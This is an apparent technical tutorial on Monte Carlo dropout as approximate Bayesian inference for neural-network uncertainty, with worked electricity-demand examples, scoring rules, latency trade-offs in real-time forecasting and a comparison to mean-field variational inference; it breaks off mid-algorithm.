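# Dropout and Bayesian Uncertainty Estimates in Neural Networks, and Their Cost in Real-Time Forecasting

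## Predictive uncertainty, dropout and forecasting deadlines

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates how far off a neural network's prediction may be. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, fitted to examples, and it normally returns a single value for each input. MC dropout runs the network several times on the same input, leaving out different randomly chosen parts each time, and uses the spread of the results as the uncertainty estimate. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani presented it in 2016 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, the branch of statistics that attaches probability distributions to unknown quantities. Many of the other approximations also need repeated runs for each prediction. Gal and Ghahramani wrote that MC dropout's runs can be done in parallel without adding to the running time. Later authors call the repeated runs a bottleneck, and some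 say these methods need too much computation for fast forecasting.

### Why a point forecast is not enough

Suppose a network forecasts that electricity demand in a region will average 20,000 megawatts (MW) over the next minute. The grid operator has to match supply to demand, so it keeps some generation in reserve in case the forecast is too low. If the forecast errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 50 MW, a reserve of 100 MW is enough in about 98 minutes out of 100. If the standard deviation is 500 MW, the same reserve is enough in only about 58. The operator cannot distinguish these cases from the point forecast, which is 20,000 MW in both.

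*Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods, lists power balancing, hospital planning and financial risk among the decisions where the extremes matter more than the expected outcome. All of them need a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for every range of values that demand might take. A common summary of this distribution is the prediction interval. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95 times in 100.

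### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data. For example, records of past electricity demand cannot predict exactly when thousands of households will switch on their kettles, and more records of the same kind will not help. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model. A network fitted to mild summers has little data to constrain its forecast for a 40-degree afternoon, and data from a few such afternoons would narrow the range.

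The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A coin toss normally counts as pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, define uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise call the decomposition a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

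The convention is also disputed. A straight line fitted to data that follow a quadratic curve leaves large errors. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, one school calls these errors aleatoric because no straight line can remove them, while another says they are not aleatoric because a curved model could remove them.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty cannot be defined both as what the standard mutual-information formula measures (roughly, how much the outcome would reveal about the model) and as what vanishes as training data accumulate. The counterexample contains no noise, so the formula counts all the uncertainty as epistemic. No amount of data of the kind the model encounters in use reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation obtained in a different way removes it completely.

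A similar problem arose in an early test of Bayesian neural networks on electricity data. The physicist David MacKay won a contest, held from December 1992 to April 1993, to predict a building's hourly energy use from the weather. The organisers did not ask for error bars. *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* reports that his electricity forecasts were about 50 kilowatts too high on average. He learned afterwards that students had stayed away for the first weeks of the test period and that the computer science department had moved out. More hourly readings from the autumn would not have revealed the move, but asking someone at the university would have.

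### Weights, layers and dropout

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes the outputs $y_j$ of the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight $w_j$, adds the products and a constant $b$ (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function $f$:

$$\text{output} = f\Big(\sum_j w_j y_j + b\Big)$$

A common choice of $f$ is the rectifier, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The first layer takes inputs such as recent demand, temperature and time of day, and the last layer outputs the forecast. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on known examples.

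A large network can fit the accidents of its training data and then do badly on new data, a fault known as overfitting. Geoffrey Hinton and four colleagues introduced dropout as a remedy in 2012, and the same group, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, gave a fuller account. At each presentation of a training example, a random draw deletes every unit with probability $p$, the dropout rate, together with its connections. The training step then adjusts only the "thinned" network that is left. A unit cannot rely on particular partners being present, so it has to be useful in many combinations. Deleting 20% of the input units and 50% of the hidden units (those between input and output) often worked best. (The paper writes $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, which is $1-p$ in the present notation.)

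In a small example, three units with outputs 4, 2 and 5 feed another unit through weights 3, 1 and 2, with no bias. Without dropout, the sum is 12 + 2 + 10 = 24. Dropping each unit with probability $p = 0.5$ gives eight equally likely thinned networks, whose sums are 0, 2, 10, 12, 12, 14, 22 and 24, with a mean of 12. For prediction, Srivastava and colleagues switch dropout off and multiply every weight by $1-p$. The weights become 1.5, 0.5 and 1, so a single run gives 12, the mean of all eight networks.

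When $f$ is non-linear, weight scaling is only approximate. If the third weight is changed to −2 and each sum is put through a rectifier, the eight outputs average 4.25, while the network with scaled weights gives 2. Srivastava and colleagues accepted the approximation because a network with $n$ units has $2^n$ thinned versions, too many to average one by one. They also described using many large, separately trained networks at prediction time as infeasible where a quick response matters. MC dropout gives up some of the speed of weight scaling because it leaves the deletions on at prediction time, in order to use the spread of outputs (0 to 24 in the example) that weight scaling discards.

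### Bayes' rule and the predictive integral

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, though many other settings may fit the data about as well and give different forecasts on unfamiliar inputs. A Bayesian treatment keeps all of them in play. Let $w$ stand for all the weights and biases together and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive, and the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the data under a given setting. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

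$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The forecast of an outcome $y$ for a new input $x$ then averages over every setting, in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose that only three settings were possible, with forecasts of 19,900, 20,000 and 20,100 MW and posterior probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Suppose also that each allows for noise with a standard deviation of 50 MW. The averaged forecast is 20,000 MW. Its variance is 2,500 from the noise plus 5,000 from the disagreement between settings, which makes a standard deviation of about 87 MW. The same sum holds in general:

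$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)] + \mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w])$$

The average noise is the aleatoric part, and the variance between settings is the epistemic part. Methods that ignore the posterior leave out the epistemic part, so in this example they would give 50 MW instead of 87 MW.

Nobody can compute the integral for a real network, which has one dimension for every weight. Trying ten values for each of 100 weights would take $10^{100}$ runs, and one of the digit-reading networks in the dropout paper had more than 65 million parameters. The integral can't be solved algebraically either, because the weights pass through non-linear functions in layer after layer, and the resulting product of likelihood and prior has no formula that anyone can integrate. The denominator $p(D)$ is an integral over the same number of dimensions. The posterior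 also has many separate peaks. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements of any one solution.

Practical methods therefore approximate the exact posterior, and three of the main approaches date from the early 1990s. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used a Gaussian approximation around the trained weights and derived error bars for the network's output. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, gave each weight its own mean and variance, treated the weights as independent, and penalised distributions that differed from the prior. This was an early form of variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Radford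 Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1995), used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which simulates a path through the space of weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

Computing time was an issue from the start, though at first mainly in fitting. The networks in MacKay's contest entry had four to eight hidden units, and MacKay judged the Bayesian overhead "not severe" for networks with a few hundred weights. Fitting a single model still took about a day on a workstation of the time.

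### Scoring a predictive distribution

Each minute supplies one outcome, so a predictive distribution can be checked only over many forecasts. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. For 95% intervals it should be close to 95%. Coverage means little without the interval width, as three invented sets of 95% intervals for the same 100 minutes show:

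| Interval around the point forecast | Width | Outcomes covered | Average distance outside, when missed | Mean Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±100 MW | 200 MW | 95 of 100 | 20 MW | 240 |
| ±5,000 MW | 10,000 MW | 100 of 100 | no misses | 10,000 |
| ±20 MW | 40 MW | 30 of 100 | 35 MW | 1,020 |

The widest intervals cover every outcome and are useless, since an operator who took them seriously would hold a quarter of the region's demand in reserve. The Winkler score in the last column combines width and misses. For an interval from $L$ to $U$ with target coverage $1-\alpha$, it is

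$$W = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance of the outcome outside the interval})$$

and lower is better. At 95% the multiplier is 40, so a miss by 20 MW adds 800 to the score for that minute.

Average coverage can also hide failures. If intervals cover 99% of outcomes in nine-tenths of the minutes but only 59% in the remaining tenth, which may be the evening peak, overall coverage is still 95%.

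Other scores take in the whole distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution $F$, the probability of a value at or below each point, with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome $y$:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz$$

Lower is better, and the unit is that of the forecast. For a bare point forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. If demand turns out to be 20,100 MW, the point forecast of 20,000 MW scores 100, and a Gaussian around the same value with a standard deviation of 50 MW scores about 73. When a method returns a set of $T$ outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$ instead of a formula, an estimate comes directly from them:

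$$\mathrm{CRPS} \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}|y_t - y| - \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{s,t}|y_s - y_t|$$

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. It penalises overconfidence much more heavily than CRPS does. For example, suppose two Gaussian forecasts are centred on 20,000 MW, with standard deviations of 50 and 500 MW. The narrow forecast scores 2.3 higher if demand is exactly 20,000 MW, but about 47 lower if demand is 500 MW away. A few minutes with such misses can decide a comparison, so a ranking by average log-likelihood may differ from one by CRPS, which for large misses grows only in proportion to the error.

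### Latency, throughput and deadlines

Latency is the time from receiving an input to issuing the forecast. It includes preparing the data, waiting for a free processor, running the network and, with MC dropout, turning the outputs into an interval. Throughput is the number of forecasts completed per second. High throughput doesn't guarantee low latency. A processor that handles 1,000 inputs together in 50 milliseconds completes 20,000 forecasts a second, but each forecast takes at least 50 milliseconds.

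Published running times do not always measure either quantity. Besher and colleagues define inference time as the wall-clock time a fitted model takes to generate its predictive samples, which excludes the time needed to receive and prepare live data. Their test series are monthly, hourly and daily, so a few extra seconds would rarely matter.

Whether the extra evaluations of the network matter depends on the deadline, the latest moment at which a forecast is still useful. This is often when the next observation arrives. Suppose one evaluation of the network on one input, called a pass, takes 2 milliseconds, so 100 sequential passes take 0.2 seconds. An operator who refreshes a demand forecast every five seconds has ample time for them. With a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the ordinary network's single pass finishes in time, but 100 passes do not unless the hardware can run enough of them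 at once. With a deadline of 100 microseconds, even a single pass is too slow, however uncertainty is estimated.

High-frequency forecasting here means producing forecasts at intervals from a few seconds down to microseconds. The data are dynamic if their behaviour changes over time, as the electricity use of MacKay's building did when the computer scientists left. Such changes can require more computing time, because weights fitted to last month's data may need refitting while the model is still producing forecasts.

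## The theory of dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that ordinary dropout training performs approximate Bayesian inference without any change to the network or its training. In their reading, each random thinning of the network is one draw from an approximate posterior over the weights, so repeated passes with dropout switched on give an approximate predictive distribution. The full derivation is in an appendix, Gal and Ghahramani (2015), *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which starts with one hidden layer and then adds more. The steps below follow that derivation but use $p$ for the dropout rate, while $p(\cdot)$ still denotes a probability or a density.

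### Dropout as a random draw of weights

Deleting a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. In the earlier example, three units with outputs 4, 2 and 5 fed another unit through weights 3, 1 and 2. Deleting the second unit takes 2 off the sum, and so does changing its weight from 1 to 0. A random deletion of units is therefore a random draw of weights. If $M$ holds the trained weights of a layer, with one row for each unit that feeds it, the draw is

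$$W = \mathrm{diag}(z)\,M, \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

Training adjusts $M$, and a random number generator supplies the zeros and ones, so each choice of $M$ defines a distribution $q(w)$ over weight settings. In the example with $p = 0.5$, $q$ gives probability 1/8 to each of eight settings. The aim is to find the $M$ that brings $q$ closest to the posterior $p(w \mid D)$.

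The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average under $q$ of the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. It is zero only if they are identical. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = -\int q(w)\log p(D \mid w)\,dw + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) + \log p(D)$$

The last term contains the intractable integral, but it doesn't depend on $M$, so it doesn't affect which $M$ is best. The other two terms measure the fit to the data and the divergence from the prior.

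### The two terms and their match with dropout training

For the first term, we assume that each outcome $y_n$ equals the network's output $\hat{y}_n$ plus Gaussian noise with variance $1/\tau$. Here $\tau$ is the precision, so a high $\tau$ means little noise. The negative log-likelihood of one data point is then $\frac{\tau}{2}(y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2$ plus a constant, and that of the whole data set is the sum over its $N$ points.

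Computing the exact average over $q$ would require evaluating every possible mask (pattern of zeros and ones) for every data point. Gal and Ghahramani instead draw one random mask per data point, and draw a new one each time the point comes up in training, as dropout training does. The estimate is noisy but right on average. Suppose the target in the example is 12. The eight thinned networks have squared errors of 144, 100, 4, 0, 0, 4, 100 and 144, with a mean of 62. Each mask yields one of these errors, and over many presentations their average approaches 62.

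The mean output in this example equals the target, so the whole 62 comes from the spread of the outputs. Training with dropout therefore penalises the spread as well as the error of the mean.

The second term needs a prior. Gal and Ghahramani give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/l^2$. The number $l$ is the prior length-scale. A short length-scale allows large weights and functions that change quickly with the input, and a long one favours smooth functions. With $m$ for the biases, which dropout leaves alone, they approximate the divergence as

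$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) \approx \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2}\|m\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\|M\|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the trained weights. The factor $1-p$ appears because a row of weights is present in only that share of the draws.

This step is not strictly rigorous, because $q$ puts all its probability on isolated points while the prior is a smooth density, which makes the divergence between them infinite. The appendix avoids this by replacing each point with a Gaussian about as narrow as a computer's rounding error. The infinite part then becomes a large constant that does not affect the choice of $M$. The formula also relies on layers having many units.

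Adding the two terms and dividing by $\tau N$ gives

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2 + \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}\|M\|^2 + \frac{l^2}{2N\tau}\|m\|^2$$

Ordinary dropout training minimises the same squared error under random masks, usually with a penalty $\lambda\|M\|^2$ on large weights, known as weight decay, and a similar penalty on the biases. The two objectives agree if

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\tau}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \tau = \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}$$

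Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted $q$, for some combination of $l$ and $\tau$.

### The link to deep Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani reached this result through Gaussian processes, which put probabilities directly on functions. The covariance function of a Gaussian process sets how closely the outputs for any two inputs should agree. It might make electricity demand at 20 and 21 degrees nearly equal, for example, and demand at 20 and 40 degrees almost unrelated. Given $N$ data points, a Gaussian process gives a mean and an error bar for every input, but the exact calculation takes time proportional to $N^3$.

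The appendix starts from a Gaussian process whose covariance function is an average over infinitely many random hidden units. Averaging over only $K$ units turns the Gaussian process into a network with one hidden layer of $K$ units. A deep Gaussian process, which feeds the output of one Gaussian process into the next, corresponds in the same way to a network with several layers. Training that network with dropout approximates the posterior of the deep Gaussian process. The appendix adds that the same result can be read as variational inference in a Bayesian neural network, as in the steps above.

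Because of this link, the function $f$ inside the units helps determine the covariance function, and therefore how uncertainty behaves far from the data. Gal and Ghahramani fitted networks to about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and extended the predictions past the end of the record. The uncertainty kept growing in networks with rectifiers but stayed bounded in those with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends.

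The appendix also states that the dropout model "is not calibrated", because the uncertainty of a Gaussian process depends on the covariance function the user picks. A standard deviation of 5 may be unusually large for one model and small for another. The appendix suggests ranking each new uncertainty against those on the training set. This identifies the relatively uncertain forecasts but does not produce a 95% interval.

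### Predicting with T passes

To forecast the outcome for a new input:

1. Leave dropout on and draw a fresh mask for every layer.
2. Run the network and store the output $\hat{y}_t$.
3. Repeat until there are $T$ outputs.
4. Use their mean as the forecast, and their variance plus $1/\tau$ as the predictive variance.

In symbols,

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2$$

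The term $1/\tau$ is the aleatoric part and the variance of the passes is the epistemic part.

Suppose five passes return 10.2, 9.6, 10.5, 9.9 and 10.3. Their mean is 10.1 and their variance is 0.10. With $p = 0.1$, $l = 1$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the formula gives $\tau = 0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, so the noise variance, $1/\tau$, is 0.22. The two variances add up to 0.32, which gives a standard deviation of 0.57. A Gaussian 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from about 9.0 to 11.2.

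Without the noise term, the standard deviation falls to 0.32 and the interval shrinks to 9.5–10.7. If the full calculation is right, this interval covers only about 73% of outcomes. The shortfall grows as the variance of the passes falls. At a variance of 0.01, an interval built from the passes alone would cover about 32%.

The omission is common. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, observe that in non-Bayesian networks the noise parameter is often fixed as part of the weight decay "and ignored". More recently, Chavare (2026) gives a formula without it in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, where a network imitates simulations of a bumper hitting a barrier. The omission probably does little harm there, because a simulation has no measurement noise. The same omission would make the intervals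 too narrow for electricity demand, which is noisy.

Even when the noise term is present, its size depends on details that are easy to get wrong. All the intervals below use the same five passes and the same $\lambda$:

| Calculation | $1/\tau$ | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.22 | 0.57 | 9.0 to 11.2 |
| Noise term left out | 0 | 0.32 | 9.5 to 10.7 |
| Length-scale $l = 2$ | 0.06 | 0.39 | 9.3 to 10.9 |
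| Training loss without the factor ½ | 0.11 | 0.46 | 9.2 to 11.0 |
| Software that scales up the surviving units | 0.18 | 0.53 | 9.1 to 11.1 |
| $p$ in place of $1-p$ in the formula | 2.00 | 1.45 | 7.3 to 12.9 |

The fourth and fifth rows are correct for software with those conventions. Many programs minimise the plain mean squared error, without the ½ in the appendix, which doubles the $\tau$ for a given $\lambda$. Many also divide the outputs of the surviving units by $1-p$ during training, so that weights need no scaling at prediction time. This scaling changes the formula to $\tau = l^2/(2N\lambda(1-p))$.

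The last row is an error that the literature makes easy to make. Gal and Ghahramani's 2016 paper uses $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so its formula is $\tau = pl^2/(2N\lambda)$. *Fault Detection and Identification Using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sun, Paiva and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for chemical plants, defines $p$ as the dropout probability but prints the same formula. The mistake makes no difference at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.1$ it makes the noise variance nine times too large.

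The accuracy of the uncertainty estimate also depends on the number of passes, $T$. If the outputs are roughly Gaussian, their estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 24% for 10 passes, 7% for 100 and 2% for 1,000. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their figures and judged that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. When most of the variance comes from $1/\tau$, an error in the epistemic part hardly changes the interval, so a small $T$ may be enough.

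The mean and variance also leave out the shape of the distribution. The method's full predictive distribution is an average of $T$ Gaussians, one centered on each output, and Gal and Ghahramani expected it to have many peaks. Their log-likelihood scores use that average. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean instead treats the distribution as a single Gaussian.

### What the derivation assumes

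The approximate posterior lets each unit be either wholly present or wholly absent. The surviving weights always have the same values, so $q$ cannot express the belief that a weight is 3, give or take 0.1. For a plain weighted sum, the variance between passes is

$$p(1-p)\sum_j (w_j y_j)^2$$

In the three-unit example this is $0.25 \times (144 + 4 + 100) = 62$. With the same weights and $p = 0.1$ it would be about 22. The number of data points doesn't appear in the formula, so more data can narrow the spread only by changing the trained weights. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) calls this a degeneracy of dropout with a fixed rate. The network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it can't shrink them far while still fitting the data. Some critics cite this behaviour as a reason not to call the method Bayesian.

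The derivation also requires dropout before every layer of weights, but many networks have it only near the output. In the appendix's interpretation, such a network combines an approximate posterior for some layers with a single best estimate for the rest. The interval then omits uncertainty about the layers without dropout.

The prior depends on $l$, which the user has to choose. In their benchmark tests, Gal and Ghahramani set $l$ to 0.01 for most data sets, searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data (examples held back from training), and then used the formula to find $\lambda$. The noise level therefore came from observed errors. A forecaster who tunes $\lambda$ for accuracy and then assumes $l = 1$ has not checked the noise level against observed errors. As the table shows, changing $l$ from 1 to 2 cuts the noise variance to a quarter, even though the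 network and the data stay the same.

A single $\tau$ also means that the noise variance is the same for every input, so a demand forecast for four in the morning gets the same noise variance as one for the evening peak. Adding up the log-likelihoods of separate points assumes that their errors are independent given the weights, but errors in time series often have the same sign for a while, as MacKay's did when the students were away.

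Finally, the user sets $p$, often with a grid search, which trains the network once for each candidate value and compares the results. With five candidate rates for each of four layers, the search takes 625 training runs, one for each combination.

### One mask for a whole sequence

Many forecasting networks are recurrent. A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

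$$h_t = f(x_t W + h_{t-1} U + b)$$

The same $W$, $U$ and $b$ apply at every step. Early attempts to use dropout on the recurrent connections $U$ worked poorly, and researchers concluded that applying $U$ repeatedly amplified the noise. In *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals therefore applied dropout only to the non-recurrent connections.

The Bayesian interpretation suggests a different remedy, described in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015). Each dropout mask represents one draw of the weights. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, the mask must stay fixed for the whole sequence. This applies to the masks on the inputs, outputs and recurrent connections.

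Suppose a unit has to carry information through 24 hourly steps, with a dropout rate of 0.25. If a new mask is sampled at each step, the unit survives all 24 steps with probability $0.75^{24}$, or about 0.1%. If the same mask is used for the whole sequence, the probability is 75%, and the rest of the network can learn to do without the unit in the other 25% of sequences.

Gal and Ghahramani tested the method on predicting the next word in English text. The standard score for this task is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The large network of Zaremba and colleagues scored 78.4. Fixed masks lowered this to 75.2 with ordinary weight scaling and to 73.4 with the average of 1,000 passes. The method in *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) reportedly did better than Gal and Ghahramani's in almost all cases.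 These results compare accuracy, and Gal and Ghahramani left the quality of the uncertainty estimates to future work.

In a live forecast, fixed masks require a separate hidden state for each pass. A program that updates the forecast with every observation can keep $T$ hidden states, each with its own mask, and advance them all one step when new data arrive. Otherwise it has to rerun the whole input sequence $T$ times for each update.

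### Learning the dropout rate

Concrete dropout, the method of Gal and colleagues, replaces the grid search by training $p$ together with the weights. The squared error alone is no guide to $p$, because it would usually favour a rate of zero. The missing piece is a part of the KL divergence that is constant when $p$ is fixed, and that ordinary training can therefore leave out. For a layer with $K$ input units,

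$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2}\|M\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(p), \qquad \mathcal{H}(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}(p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$, so this term pulls the rate towards one half, and more strongly in wide layers. Fitting the data pulls the rate towards zero, and because the objective divides the KL term by $N$, this effect becomes relatively stronger as the dataset grows and the learned rate falls.

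There is one obstacle. Training follows derivatives, and a mask of zeros and ones changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative with respect to $p$. Gal and colleagues use a smooth substitute from *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), by Maddison, Mnih and Teh. ("Concrete" is short for "continuous relaxation of discrete".) A random number $u$ between 0 and 1 determines

$$\tilde{z} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\Big[\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\Big]\right)$$

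where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The program multiplies the unit's output by $1-\tilde{z}$, so a value near 1 deletes the unit. At $p = 0.1$ and a temperature $t$ of 0.1, a draw of $u = 0.95$ gives 0.9994 and a draw of 0.5 gives practically zero. Most units are therefore almost fully on or off, but a small change in $p$ now produces a small change in the output, which training can follow.

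Gal and colleagues tested this on synthetic data from $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the amount of data grew, the epistemic uncertainty shrank and the noise estimate approached the true value of 1. On a set of standard regression problems, the input layer's dropout rate always fell to essentially zero.

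The user still has to determine the strength of the pull towards 0.5. In the original method, it follows from $N$ and $\tau$, but Chavare, with 85 training simulations, gave it a fixed weight of 0.001. All 25 rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. These final rates may depend on the chosen weight, in which case the user is setting a weight by hand instead of the dropout rates.

Concrete dropout shortens tuning and adds almost no computation to each pass, but a forecast still takes $T$ passes. The learned dropout rate also changes only during training, so if demand patterns shift while the model is in use, the rate stays at the value that suited the old data until training resumes.

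### Predicting the noise

The constant noise level is the easiest assumption to remove. Kendall and Gal give the network a second output, $s = \log\sigma^2$, which is its estimate of the log noise variance for the input at hand. Training minimises the average over data points of

$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat{y})^2 + \frac{1}{2}s$$

Training does not require the true noise levels, because the loss is lowest when the predicted noise matches the typical size of the errors for similar inputs. For example, if a demand forecast misses by 100 MW, the loss is 5.9 with a predicted standard deviation of 50 MW, 5.1 with 100 MW, and 6.2 with 500 MW. Inputs with high predicted noise also have less influence on the fit, because $e^{-s}$ shrinks their squared errors.

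With dropout on, pass $t$ returns both a forecast $\hat{y}_t$ and a noise variance $\sigma_t^2$. The average of the noise variances takes the place of $1/\tau$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t^2 - \bar{y}^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\sigma_t^2$$

This removes the dependence of the noise level on $l$ and $\lambda$, and with it most of the rows in the table above.

The second output, the predicted noise variance, is also available without MC dropout, from a single pass with dropout off. Kendall and Gal found that it added negligible computation, but alone it misses unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks to estimate distances from single photographs of outdoor scenes, then tested them on indoor scenes. The average epistemic variance rose from 2.78 to 4.87, while the predicted noise variance fell slightly, from 0.49 to 0.46. A forecaster with only the noise output could expect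 wider intervals at the evening peak, but not necessarily on the first 40-degree afternoon the model encounters.

### The claim of constant running time

Gal and Ghahramani (2016) state that the passes can run concurrently, "resulting in constant running time identical to that of standard dropout". The passes are independent because each needs only the input, the trained weights and its own masks, so a program can copy the input $T$ times and process the copies as one batch. Sun and colleagues repeat the argument and conclude that the method suits online monitoring. The chemical process in their main test supplies new measurements every three minutes.

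Running the passes in parallel still takes $T$ times the arithmetic of one pass if dropout acts from the first layer on. The time stays constant only if the processor has enough idle capacity and memory to run all the passes at once. Gal and Ghahramani report running times for tuning and training, but they support constant prediction time only with the argument that the passes can run in parallel. A year later, Kendall and Gal described a large image network for which memory limits often made 50 passes take 50 times as long as one. They noted that the slowdown is much smaller if only the last few layers contain dropout, since the earlier layers then need to run only once. Restricting dropout in this way treats the earlier weights as certain.

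## The theory of other Bayesian approximations and what each assumes

MC dropout represents the posterior by switching units on and off at random. Other methods use Gaussian distributions over the weights, sets of weights drawn from a simulation, or several separately trained networks. Each method leaves out a different part of the posterior and needs a different amount of memory and computation.

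A model with two weights, whose posterior has an exact formula, makes the differences visible. It forecasts how far demand will be from normal, in MW, from the readings of two thermometers in degrees above normal:

$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Both thermometers read exactly 1 in all 99 observations, and the noise standard deviation is 1 MW. The data therefore determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ precisely but contain no information about the difference between the weights. In the exact posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the correlation between them is −0.99, so if one weight is higher than expected, the other is almost certainly lower by about the same amount. The epistemic standard deviation of the forecast is 0.10 MW when both thermometers read 1. When one reads 1 and the other −1, it is 1.41 MW,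 the same as before any data arrived.

### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference minimises the same two terms as the dropout derivation, but gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, as Hinton and van Camp did in 1993. They used exact formulas for the integrals, which exist only for very simple networks. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, estimated the integrals from random draws of the weights, which works for almost any network. In a speech recogniser with 139,536 weights, learning a mean and a variance for each weight cut the error rate from 27.1% to 23.8%, but training took 384 passes through the data instead of 44.

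Graves's gradient for the variances was only approximate. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, derived an unbiased one for an algorithm they called Bayes by Backprop. It rests on a change of variables known as reparameterisation:

$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Because all the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, the loss has ordinary derivatives with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. With the terms collected, the training loop is:

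1. Draw a new $\varepsilon$ for every weight.
2. Set $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$.
3. Run the network with these weights and compute the usual gradient $g$, which is the slope of the negative log-likelihood plus the negative log-prior.
4. Move $\mu$ a small step against $g$, and $\sigma$ a small step against $g\varepsilon - 1/\sigma$.
5. Go back to step 1.

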